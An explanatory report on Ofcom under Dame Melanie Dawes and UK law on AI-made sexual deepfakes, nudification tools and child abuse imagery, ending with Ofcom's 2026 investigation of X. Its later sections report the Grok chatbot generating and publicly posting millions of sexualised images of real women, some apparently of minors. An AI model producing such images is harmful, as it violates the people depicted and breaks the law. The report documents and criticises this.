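# Melanie Dawes and Ofcom on AI-generated sexual imagery, deepfakes and nudification tools

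## What UK law requires of online services about AI-generated sexual images

Dame Melanie Dawes is the chief executive of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. She took up the post on 2 March 2020, according to Ofcom's *Senior Management Team (SMT)* (2024), after a civil service career that ended with five years as permanent secretary (the most senior official) at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. Ofcom already oversaw broadcasting, telecoms and the airwaves. The Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, made it the regulator of social media, search engines and pornography sites as well. Oliver Griffiths is Ofcom's group director for online safety.

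Part of Ofcom's work concerns sexual images made with AI. Some are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning illegal sexual imagery of anyone under 18, whether photographed or computer-generated. Others are sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual or intimate images of real people made or altered with AI. A nudification tool is an app, site or feature that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or near-nude one. Ofcom's powers over these images and tools depend a good deal on where the image was made and who else could see it.

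### What is a crime for the person who does it

Criminal law applies to the individual who makes, keeps or shares the image, and the police enforce it. Ofcom (2026) summarised the law in an update on 3 February 2026. Possessing an intimate or sexual image of a child is a crime, whether the image is a photograph or artificial. Sharing an intimate image of a person of any age without their consent, or threatening to do so, is also a crime, even if the image is AI-generated. Creating or requesting such an image became a crime on 6 February 2026.

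That last change closed a gap. Before it, someone who used an AI tool to undress a photograph of an adult colleague, but neither shared the result nor threatened to, fell outside the offences of sharing or threatening to share an intimate image. The new offences apply even if the image never goes online, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons pointed out in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026). Parliament had already passed them in the Data (Use and Access) Act, but ministers had not yet brought them into force. The gap was much smaller for sexual images of children, because possessing one was already an offence.

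### What the Act asks of companies

The Online Safety Act regulates companies' systems and processes, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). Ofcom does not order platforms to delete particular posts and cannot resolve individual complaints. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself on a social network has to report it to the network. She can also tell Ofcom, which will use her report as evidence about whether the company does enough to protect its users. One illegal picture on a site therefore does not by itself prove a breach, and Ofcom has to look at the systems and processes the company had in place.

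Most of the relevant duties fall on user-to-user services, which the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines as internet services on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. This definition is broad enough to cover both X (formerly Twitter) and a small forum.

A provider's first duty, under section 9 of the Act, is to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" illegal content risk assessment. It must separately estimate how likely its users are to encounter each kind of priority illegal content, which is content amounting to any of the more than 130 offences that the Act singles out for special effort. These offences include intimate image abuse and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The provider must also consider how quickly and widely its algorithms could spread such content, which features increase the risk, and how its business model increases or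 reduces it.

Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) tells providers to review the assessment at least once a year. Section 9(4) also requires them to make a further assessment before any significant change to the design or operation of their service. The section doesn't define "significant", but giving a chatbot the power to edit strangers' photographs and post the results in public would very likely qualify. If so, the company should have considered the risk of undressed images before launch and should have a record of doing so, because providers must keep written records of their assessments.

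Next come the safety duties. Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* obliges a provider to use proportionate measures to

- prevent people from encountering priority illegal content on the service;
- reduce the risk that anyone uses the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence;
- reduce the other risks of harm that its own assessment has identified;
- keep to a minimum the time for which priority illegal content stays up, and take down any illegal content swiftly once it knows of it.

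A company therefore cannot just wait for complaints about intimate image abuse or CSAM. Its duty under the Act to prevent this material covers the design of features and algorithms, decisions about blocking users, and moderation. Section 10 does not define "swiftly" in hours, though Parliament legislated in April 2026 for a 48-hour limit on reported intimate images.

The Act names two factors as especially relevant to whether a safeguard is "proportionate": what the risk assessment found, and the provider's size and capacity. A large company that has identified a serious risk therefore has little room to argue that a safeguard was too burdensome. But providers also have duties about freedom of expression and privacy, which weigh against scanning or blocking what people post.

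The duty to reduce the risk of offences covers only those on the list of priority offences. When the duties began, the list included sharing an intimate image without consent but not creating one. The creation offence was also not in force in January 2026, so Simmons & Simmons expected Ofcom's investigation of X to deal with the spread of images and leave out their creation. According to *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 will add creating and requesting such images to the list.

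Sections 20 and 21 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* require user-to-user services to let users report illegal content easily and to run a complaints procedure that leads to appropriate action. Section 7 applies both duties to all such services, whatever their size. These duties matter for deepfakes because the woman in a realistic picture knows she never posed for it, while a moderator often has no way to tell.

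Providers had to complete their first illegal content risk assessment by 16 March 2025, and the safety duties took effect the next day. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* explains that a company starting a new service has three months from launch to complete its assessment. Since 7 April 2026, providers have also had to report the child sexual abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, a duty Ofcom flagged in *Online Safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026).

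### The codes of December 2024

Section 10 leaves companies to work out what "proportionate measures" means in practice. Ofcom gives guidance on this in its codes of practice, and it published the first set, the illegal harms codes, on 16 December 2024. In the announcement, *Time for tech firms to act* (2024), Ofcom said the codes contain more than 40 measures, some for every service and others only for large or risky ones.

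Several measures apply to AI-made sexual images, though none is specific to AI. Each provider should name a senior person who is accountable for compliance. Moderation teams should have enough staff, training and performance targets to remove illegal material quickly. Reporting tools should be easy to find. Services must take down non-consensual intimate images when they become aware of them. High-risk providers should use automated tools to find CSAM by matching images against known CSAM and detecting links to web addresses that host it.

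Ofcom *recommends* these measures. The duties in the Act are compulsory, but the codes are only one way of meeting them. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, told Parliament that the codes set out measures providers "can take" (Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). A provider that adopts the recommended measures counts in law as having complied with the duty in question, while one that takes its own approach has to show that it meets the duty. For the child safety duties, Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026) tells providers to use either the code's measures or alternatives that "equally meet" those duties, and to keep records.

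This gives companies some certainty and makes the contents of the codes very important. If the codes omit a measure, Ofcom can still argue that the duty required it, but a company that has followed every measure in the codes has a strong defence. For instance, the first codes did not recommend image matching for adult victims of intimate image abuse. Ofcom listed it for consultation in 2025, and the recommendation took effect only on 30 September 2026.

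### How hash matching works, and what it misses

Hash matching is the main automated tool in the codes for finding CSAM. An analyst or moderator first confirms that an image is illegal. Software then calculates a string of characters from the image, called a hash, which acts as a digital fingerprint and is stored in a database. When a user tries to upload a file, the platform's software calculates that file's hash and compares it with those in the database, as Identity Week's *Tech platforms told to use detection technology* describes. If there is a match, the platform can block the file or pass it to a moderator. Common systems can usually still recognise a picture after small changes, such as resizing.

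In *Online Safety Act* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to get it removed, explains which services have to do this. The measure covers large user-to-user services at medium or high risk of image-based child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It also covers smaller high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and high-risk file-storage and file-sharing services of any size.

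Hash matching is limited because it only finds copies of images already in a database. If someone uses an AI model to make a new abusive image of a child and uploads it, no database holds its hash, so the upload goes through. If a user reports the image and an analyst confirms what it is, the hash enters the database and later uploads of the same image fail. By then, the person who made it could have generated fifty more, each with a different hash.

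Hash matching works well against much of the problem with photographs of real abuse, because the same files circulate for years. Image generators produce new images, and detecting those requires technology that can assess what an image shows without matching it to a known file. Murray did not lay a code recommending such technology for CSAM before Parliament until November 2026.

Ofcom also has a stronger power to require a provider to use a particular accredited technology against child sexual abuse or terrorism content. It cannot use this power until the government approves accuracy standards, and in June 2026 it was still waiting for them.

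### Which chatbots the Act covers

Parliament wrote the Act around services on which people meet each other's content. A chatbot may or may not be one of those. Ofcom explained its reading in an *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), signed by Lindsey Fussell, then interim group director for online safety. There are three ways in:

| What the chatbot does | How the Act treats it |
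|---|---|
| Lets users share its output, or chatbots they have built, with other users | User-to-user service, with the illegal content duties |
| Searches more than one website or database to answer | Search service, with its own safety duties |
| Can generate pornographic images, video or audio | Must use highly effective age assurance to keep children out |

The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things, as Ofcom repeated in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). It may cover only some of what other chatbots do. A chatbot that searches the web is a search service, for example, but a picture it creates without searching is generally not covered unless the picture is pornographic or other users can see it.

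Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies to users in public. If it posts an image that digitally undresses a real woman, Ofcom treats the image the same way as one that a person made in Photoshop and uploaded, because other users can see it. If the image amounts to intimate image abuse, it is priority illegal content. X must have assessed the risk of such content, must use proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering it, and must take it down swiftly once aware of it. The user who asked for the image may also have committed a crime.

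Suppose the same user makes the same image privately, in a standalone chatbot that has no sharing feature and did no searching. The woman has been wronged in much the same way, and the user may well have committed an offence under the law in force since 6 February 2026. But the illegal content duties do not apply to the image, because no other user can encounter it. Ofcom gave this reason in February 2026 for being unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. If the user then posts the image on X, X's duties apply from that point, wherever the image came from.

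A site that generates pornographic nudes from photographs publishes pornography, so it must run age checks that Ofcom considers highly effective. It can meet that duty even if an adult user makes a nude image of someone who never agreed to it. If the site has a public gallery where users show each other the results, it is also a user-to-user service and the illegal content duties apply. Without a gallery, the Act gives Ofcom little power to stop the site from generating nudes of people without their consent. Parliament has since turned to the criminal law to ban the tools themselves.

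Ministers accepted that the coverage was incomplete. In February 2026 the UK government (2026) announced an amendment that would let it require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content, and the Crime and Policing Act now contains such a power. The power does not itself extend the duties, however, and in October 2026 Woodhouse still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services.

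### Fines and court orders

Ofcom must complete several steps before it can penalise a company. It gathers evidence, using information requests that the company must by law answer accurately and on time. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe the company broke its duties, it issues a provisional notice of contravention. The company can reply in full before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom has said such investigations typically take months.

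Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For companies with revenue below £180 million, the maximum is £18 million, which is more than a third of revenue for a company with £50 million in revenue. A company with £2 billion in revenue could be fined up to £200 million.

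Actual fines have been far below this. Those Ofcom listed in June 2026 included £950,000 for the provider of a suicide forum and £540,000 for the message board 4chan, about 5% and 3% of the £18 million figure. Neither is a giant company, so these fines are a poor guide to how much Ofcom would fine one. Collecting the money may also be difficult. Simmons & Simmons noted that penalties against American companies may test how much influence Ofcom has over them, and that its powers already faced a legal challenge in the US courts.

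If a company will not comply, Ofcom can apply to a court for business disruption measures. The court can order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block access to it in the UK. It can make these orders on an interim basis, but only if they are appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom reserves such applications for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. In its February 2026 update, it described the legal bar for blocking a site as high and said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their potential effect on freedom of expression.

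## What Dawes and Ofcom said and did before Grok, 2024 to 2025

### Deepfakes and chatbots in 2024

Ofcom was studying sexual deepfakes before it had any power to act on them. It published a discussion paper, *Deepfake Defences* (2024), on 23 July 2024, almost eight months before the Act's safety duties took effect. It also published two polls that day and summarised them in *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024). In one, 43% of 2,000 people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months. In the other, half of 1,000 children aged 8 to 15 said the same.

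Of the adults who had seen a deepfake, 14% said they had seen a sexual one. Of this group, 64% said it showed a celebrity or public figure, 15% someone they knew and 6% themselves. 17% thought the person was under 18. The group numbered only 151, so the 6% is about nine people. Only 9% of those aged 16 and over felt confident that they could identify a deepfake, so the polls measure what people believe they saw.

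Ofcom also set out what companies could do. The measures most relevant to nudification were for developers of AI models, who could remove harmful material from the training data, refuse certain prompts, block certain outputs and test the model for weaknesses. Platforms could label AI-made content, train software to detect it and suspend users who break the rules. Ofcom said none of these measures was required. The Act does not regulate companies that only develop or host AI models, so Ofcom could only encourage them to act. Gill Whitehead, then Ofcom's online safety director, commented for the regulator and said illegal deepfakes often targeted women.

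A year later, a second Ofcom discussion paper, *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025), examined watermarks, AI labels, notes giving context, and metadata recording where a file came from. These help viewers who might otherwise be fooled, such as the target of a scam. They do much less for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a nude deepfake of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

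Ofcom's open letter on generative AI, published on 8 November 2024, was prompted by the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and by the discovery that users had built chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom did not mention sexual deepfakes in the letter, and its only example of a deepfake was material used for fraud. But its commitments covered sexual deepfakes, because it said it would regulate AI-made content "in exactly the same way as human-generated content" if users shared it, wherever they had made it.

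### The first codes

Ofcom published its illegal harms codes on 16 December 2024. In the announcement, Dawes called sites and apps "unregulated, unaccountable and unwilling to prioritise people's safety over profits". She told the BBC that this was the industry's "last chance" to make changes (*Social media given 'last chance' to tackle illegal posts*).

In a more specific letter to parliamentarians that day, she said early enforcement would concentrate on serious harms such as CSAM, fraud and children's access to pornography. She did not mention deepfakes or nudification tools, but the measures she said Ofcom was considering for 2025 included hash matching for intimate images and using AI to detect new child sexual exploitation material. AI detection would address a weakness of the December codes, which relied on matching known files.

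Dawes spoke about sexual deepfakes in February 2025, when Ofcom (2025) published draft guidance on the safety of women and girls. She listed "the trauma of a deepfake intimate image" among the risks women face online, and said many tech companies were failing to act. She had recently met Cally Jane Beech, a campaigner and influencer who had experienced this abuse.

### Child abuse images on file-sharing services

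On 17 March 2025, the day the safety duties took effect, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on CSAM at file-sharing and file-storage services, which it announced in *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025). These services let users upload and share files, and according to Ofcom's evidence, offenders were particularly likely to exploit them.

Ofcom worked with the police, the IWF and similar organisations in Canada and the United States to identify the riskiest services. It wrote to some of them, warning that it would demand their risk assessments and details of their safeguards, and would investigate any that did not engage. It wanted them to use perceptual hash matching, which finds images similar to known CSAM. Cryptographic hash matching misses more because it finds only identical files.

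Dawes told a Lords committee in October 2025 that some small file-sharing platforms had adopted hash matching after Ofcom took enforcement action. In January 2026 Ofcom (2026) confirmed this and added that other providers had taken steps to keep people in the UK off their sites. It gave no numbers, but said these steps had "significantly reduced" the chance of people in the UK encountering illegal content there. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) secured better protections from another file-sharing service through the programme.

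Blocking UK visitors is the weaker of the two outcomes. The files may stay online for the rest of the world, and someone in Britain can still reach them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Hash matching removes the files themselves, but not newly generated ones.

### What Dawes told Parliament in 2025

Three parliamentary committees questioned Dawes between May and October 2025. No member asked her about sexual deepfakes, and she volunteered almost nothing on them.

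At the first hearing, on 6 May, Dawes and Ofcom's chair, Lord Grade, appeared before the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*The work of Ofcom*, 2025). Liz Jarvis MP asked how Ofcom was approaching AI, with the creative industries' copyright dispute in mind. Dawes talked mostly about television and mentioned "fake content or really offensive content" as a risk. When Zöe Franklin MP asked about the timetable for investigating a suicide forum, Dawes said timelines were hard to predict because Ofcom had to give the other side a chance to respond.

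Two weeks later, on 20 May, she gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for *Work of Ofcom* (2025). Emily Darlington MP asked whether the Act's transparency rules worked for small, harmful platforms. Dawes answered that Ofcom was going "straight to enforcement" against some of them, and listed a suicide forum, two pornography sites and "a nudify app", the only mention of nudification in the session. She said these companies were not engaging with Ofcom.

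Darlington also asked about pornography that is illegal to distribute offline but not online. Dawes replied that sites where users post material must meet all the illegal content duties, while traditional publishers only have to check that visitors are adults. "Keep children out of all of it, is what the Act says," she told the committee. Ofcom's case against the nudification site rested on the same duty to check that visitors are adults, though Dawes was not talking about nudification here.

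Members pressed her harder on whether Ofcom was doing enough. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, quoted the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, as calling Ofcom's implementation of the Act a "disaster". Kit Malthouse MP said an earlier appearance by Ofcom had struck several members as "completely complacent". Dawes rejected both charges. Malthouse then asked what Ofcom could do about a company abroad that refused to comply. Dawes conceded that action against small overseas companies intent on ignoring the law would be difficult, and said that at some point Ofcom would have to choose between pursuing them in foreign courts and turning to cases where it could achieve more. Malthouse suggested simply switching them off. She replied that Ofcom could seek a court order and was working out how the process would run.

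Dawes doubted that anyone should regulate AI as such, comparing the idea to regulating electricity a century or more ago. Her colleague Natalie Black, who led Ofcom's work on AI, called its approach "technology-neutral" and said this let Ofcom focus on outcomes for consumers. The only question about AI-generated images came from Dr Lauren Sullivan MP, who asked about pictures that show religions in a negative light.

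Dawes said most about the gaps in the Act on 14 October, in evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Ofcom leadership*, 2025). Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge asked whether Ofcom could keep up with harms from AI chatbots. Dawes said the Act covered many chatbots, including ChatGPT, which Ofcom regulated as a search service, but acknowledged that some self-standing chatbots were "not caught in the way that we would want". She said she would be very surprised if Parliament did not want to amend the Act at some point. This was before the controversy over Grok made the gap urgent, and she did not connect it with sexual images.

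Lord Knight of Weymouth asked whether Ofcom would publish any changes to the law that it recommended to ministers. Dawes said she was "quite reluctant" to do so, because legislation was a matter for Parliament and talk of new laws might distract companies from obeying the existing law. But she said Ofcom would tell the government when it found it could not act.

The pace of enforcement came up repeatedly. Baroness Owen quoted the Molly Rose Foundation's description of Ofcom's approach as "slow and reactive", and Dawes disagreed, calling the codes a step change for the industry. When Baroness Fleet made the same criticism, Dawes conceded more, saying "Nothing is fast enough; I feel that quite often." She argued that Ofcom had first had to build the system, and that the children's codes had been in force only since late July. That explains the delay in enforcing rules but doesn't address harms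 the rules left out. For those, her answer was to add measures to the codes over time, an approach she called "bank-and-build".

### The fine on Undress.cc

The "nudify app" Dawes had mentioned in May was Undress.cc, a website run by Itai Tech Ltd. Its AI tools let users edit photographs to make people appear naked, BBC News reported in *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. On 20 November 2025 Ofcom (2025) fined the company £50,000 for not using highly effective age assurance to keep children out, and another £5,000 for not answering a formal information request on time.

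Ofcom opened its case against Itai Tech on 9 May 2025, according to its *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025). Soon afterwards, the company blocked visitors with UK internet addresses, which Ofcom took into account when it set the fine. Ofcom sent an information request on 24 June and widened the investigation when Itai Tech did not respond. It issued a provisional notice of contravention on 17 September, after which Itai Tech provided the missing information. The company paid the fine, and Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

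Ofcom imposed the £50,000 penalty for a breach of section 81 of the Act, which requires services that publish pornography themselves to check users' ages. The other penalty was for not answering Ofcom's request. Neither was for making the images. Itai Tech could have met both duties and still let UK users make nude pictures of their colleagues, because the age-check duty protected children from seeing the site's output but did not protect the women in the photographs.

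The case still did some good, because Undress.cc became unavailable to ordinary UK users, roughly what a ban would have achieved. But people elsewhere could still use it on photographs of British women, and the fine was less than 0.3% of the £18 million Ofcom can impose even on a small company.

Dawes had told MPs in May that she takes no part in enforcement decisions, an arrangement meant to keep them objective, so the decision cannot simply be credited to her either. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, also spoke only of protecting children from pornography when she commented on the fine.

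### The guidance on women and girls

Five days later, on 25 November 2025, Ofcom published its final guidance on the safety of women and girls. In her open letter to companies, *A safer life online for women and girls*, Dawes (2025) called it "shocking, but perhaps not surprising" that people had mostly used deepfake technology to make and share intimate images of women without their consent. In a letter to three committee chairs the same day, she also included deepfakes among the intimate images that people share without consent.

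In *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025), Ofcom lists measures it wants companies to consider. These include using hash matching to find and remove non-consensual intimate images, blurring nudity unless an adult chooses to see it, telling users where to get support and how to report a possible crime, and training moderators in online abuse of women. These measures mostly apply once an image exists. "Abusability" testing, which Ofcom also lists, could work earlier, because a company tries to work out how abusers might misuse a new feature before launching it. For example, a company adding an image editor to its chatbot would test whether the editor will undress a stranger in a photograph.

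The Act required Ofcom to write the guidance, but companies do not have to follow it, and Ofcom described the measures as going "above and beyond" what the law requires of them. Dawes had presented this as an advantage in October, when she told the Lords committee that Ofcom could set a higher bar for best practice because it could not enforce the guidance.

The domestic abuse charity Refuge, the children's charity Plan International UK and the online safety organisation Internet Matters all called on the government to make the guidance mandatory, as Fox (2025) reported in *Ofcom boss*. Plan International UK argued that without penalties, Ofcom could only name and shame platforms. The End Violence Against Women Coalition said in *New Ofcom VAWG guidance is welcome but more is needed* that it wanted a mandatory code like those for child sexual abuse and terrorism. The technology secretary,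 Liz Kendall, welcomed the guidance, but she had recently warned Ofcom that it risked "losing the public's trust" if change did not come faster, according to BBC News' *Ofcom vows to name and shame platforms over online sexism*.

Dawes replied on BBC Breakfast that she did not accept that Ofcom was failing to make progress, and pointed to the new age checks on pornography sites. Her answer addressed Ofcom's general record but did not explain why a platform should adopt voluntary measures that cost it money.

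Ofcom planned to follow up the guidance by meeting companies, holding an industry roundtable in 2026 and reporting on individual providers in summer 2027 (Dawes's letter to companies gave May). If companies fell short, it would consider formally recommending changes to the Act. This went further than Dawes had been willing to go in October, but it gave companies about 18 months before Ofcom reported publicly on them. Ofcom was already consulting on a quicker route for one measure, hash matching for intimate images, which would carry legal weight if added to the codes.

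Ofcom published *Online Safety in 2025*, its first review of the new regime, on 4 December 2025. It gave the industry six priorities for 2026, including preventing child sexual abuse and making women and girls safer. None was specific to AI-generated images or nudification tools.

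## The Grok images and Ofcom's investigation of X, January to December 2026

### What Grok did, and how often

About a month after that review, Ofcom faced an emergency. Elon Musk had announced an image-editing feature for Grok in December 2025, according to a letter to Liz Kendall with 48 signatures, TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026). X users could tag the Grok account beneath someone else's photograph and ask for an altered version, which Grok posted as a public reply. Many users used the feature to undress women in photographs.

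The research group AI Forensics published the first substantial count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It covered 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. A Google AI model sorted the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the main proportions. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

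About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, though not necessarily in minimal clothing. Bouchaud went through these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women, some of them very young, wearing very little. Bouchaud did not extrapolate any of these figures from the sample to the whole of X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. An OpenAI model judged each image for photorealism, sexual content and the age of the people in it, and researchers checked the images of children by hand, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995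 images, or 65% of the sample, were sexualised.

The CCDH extrapolated from that sample to its two best-known figures, about 3 million sexualised images in total and about 23,000 of children. The figure for children is less certain. It is 0.5% of 4.6 million, so it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The estimates differ partly because the CCDH also counted images of men and children.

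None of these figures shows how many images broke British law. They cover X worldwide, and software that analyses only the finished picture can't determine whether the person in it consented. Ofcom said only that the undressed images "may amount to" intimate image abuse or pornography. The evidence about children was more direct. Kendall told MPs on 12 January that the IWF had reported "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11 (Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*).

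### Ten days in January

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. It also contacted xAI. An Ofcom spokesman promised a "swift assessment" of their answers, according to GB News' *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom*.

X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X's Safety account warned at the start of January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. But a post from the Grok account referred to "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers think, but the adequacy of the safeguards is much closer to what Ofcom has to decide than the responsibility of users is.

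Both companies replied by the deadline. After 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Helen Hayes, who chairs the Commons Education Committee, objected in a letter to Dawes that X had made the service partly paid-for when it could have stopped it at once (FE News' *MPs ‘deeply alarmed’ by Grok AI images, says Education Committee Chair*).

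Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January, a week after first contacting X (Ofcom, 2026). It examined whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken appropriate steps to prevent UK users from seeing intimate image abuse and CSAM, removed illegal content quickly and kept children from seeing pornography. Suzanne Cater, the director of enforcement, promised to treat the case as "a matter of the highest priority" while following due process.

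X restricted the feature further on 14 January and said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The next day, Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but said its investigation would continue because it still wanted to know what had gone wrong.

The restrictions had some effect. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). A paywall would mainly reduce the number of images, so the fall in their share suggests that X had also changed what Grok would produce. Ofcom had moved quickly, but India, Malaysia and the United States had also opened investigations, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Ofcom.

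### Why Ofcom did not investigate xAI

X's restrictions did not solve the problem on standalone Grok, the chatbot xAI offers through its own site and app. AI Forensics found that people could use it to make far more explicit images than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding images from Grok's image generator that appeared to show minors, and it reported them to the French authorities.

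Ofcom had said on 12 January that it was assessing whether to investigate xAI as well. On 3 February it announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, because the Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if other users can see them or if they are pornographic. Ofcom could still pursue X, although images there had become tamer and standalone Grok produced the worst ones.

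Ofcom left open whether to investigate xAI for breaking the rule on age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, records the February decision as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction, which is broader than what Ofcom said. Its timeline of the X case runs to 14 October and shows no later decision about xAI. Like the case against Undress.cc, an age-check case would not stop adults from making the images.

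The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation the same day. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* that it covers both companies. The ICO is looking at how they developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed people's personal data lawfully, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. These questions apply even if no second user saw the image, so the ICO may be able to act on images created privately where Ofcom cannot.

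### Gathering the evidence

Ofcom sent X its first legally binding information requests the week after opening the case, and more followed. Very little of what it learned is public. Ofcom confirmed in a 4 February reply to a member of the public, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI. It refused to release its January correspondence with X or to say whether X had submitted its illegal content risk assessment, because the law bars it from disclosing information it obtains about a business through its regulatory work.

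According to the same reply, companies must complete a risk assessment but need not send it to Ofcom unless Ofcom formally asks. Ofcom therefore had no guarantee of seeing X's assessment before the image editor launched.

On 17 February Ofcom gave notice of a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, which Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) lists as part of the investigation. Ofcom researchers were to test the service in February and March with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, so that they could see what users see without relying on X's description. The audit began a month after X had restricted Grok, so it can show whether the new safeguards worked but not what the old ones allowed in early January. For that, Ofcom needs X's own records. Ofcom's October account of the case does not mention what the audit found.

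On 11 August, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced a further audit, covering X, Instagram, Facebook and Telegram. Its stated purpose was to add to the evidence behind Ofcom's general online safety priorities, and the notice does not mention Grok.

Meanwhile, on 15 May, Ofcom accepted commitments from X to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. Ofcom said then that the Grok investigation was continuing, according to the technology news site DIGIT. By October X had met the agreed targets for reviewing reports, though Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled the material. These negotiated commitments did not settle whether X had broken the law, which is the question in the Grok case.

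### The narrower case

On 14 October Ofcom dropped part of the investigation, at least for the time being. It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could still open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age gate. Ofcom said this happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem.

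Ofcom then narrowed the case to make it quicker, setting aside the duties to assess risks to children, protect them from harmful content and handle complaints about that content. It made no findings on whether X had met these duties and said it might return to them if new information came to light. As a result, X faces no penalty for now over a fault that Ofcom had found.

The duties that Ofcom set aside protect children as viewers. Sexualised images of children are illegal content, so they remain part of the case, along with intimate images of adults. Ofcom is still examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, did enough to prevent and remove it, and dealt properly with users' reports and complaints.

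In early December 2026 the case was open and Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention. Ofcom said it was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe X had broken any of the remaining duties, which is the test for issuing such a notice. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that the case had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties, which may make a decision sound closer than it was. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

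X and xAI also seem not to have fixed the problem entirely. The News International cited Reuters findings that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, but it did not say when Reuters made those findings. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a video, made with Grok and shared on X, that had been digitally altered to show Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. St. Clair had started legal action against xAI in January over earlier deepfakes. Neither report measures how common such images still were.

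### Dawes's part, and the argument about speed

Politicians were pressing Ofcom before it opened the case. In November 2025, before the Grok images appeared, more than 30 MPs and peers wrote to Dawes to ask for an urgent investigation of X, PoliticsHome reported. On 7 January the Home Office minister David Hanson said the government would step in if Ofcom failed to act (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt pledges to act on X's Grok intimate deepfakes*). Kendall welcomed the investigation on 12 January but told MPs it "must not take months and months", according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*.

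Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Ofcom on 9 January to ask about its powers and next steps. In Ofcom's reply on 13 January (Ofcom, 2026), Dawes wrote that the investigation was a priority but had to follow the processes the law required, so that any findings would be "procedurally robust" and would "stick" (quoted in Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*). Onwurah said the episode showed social media companies operating "with apparent impunity".

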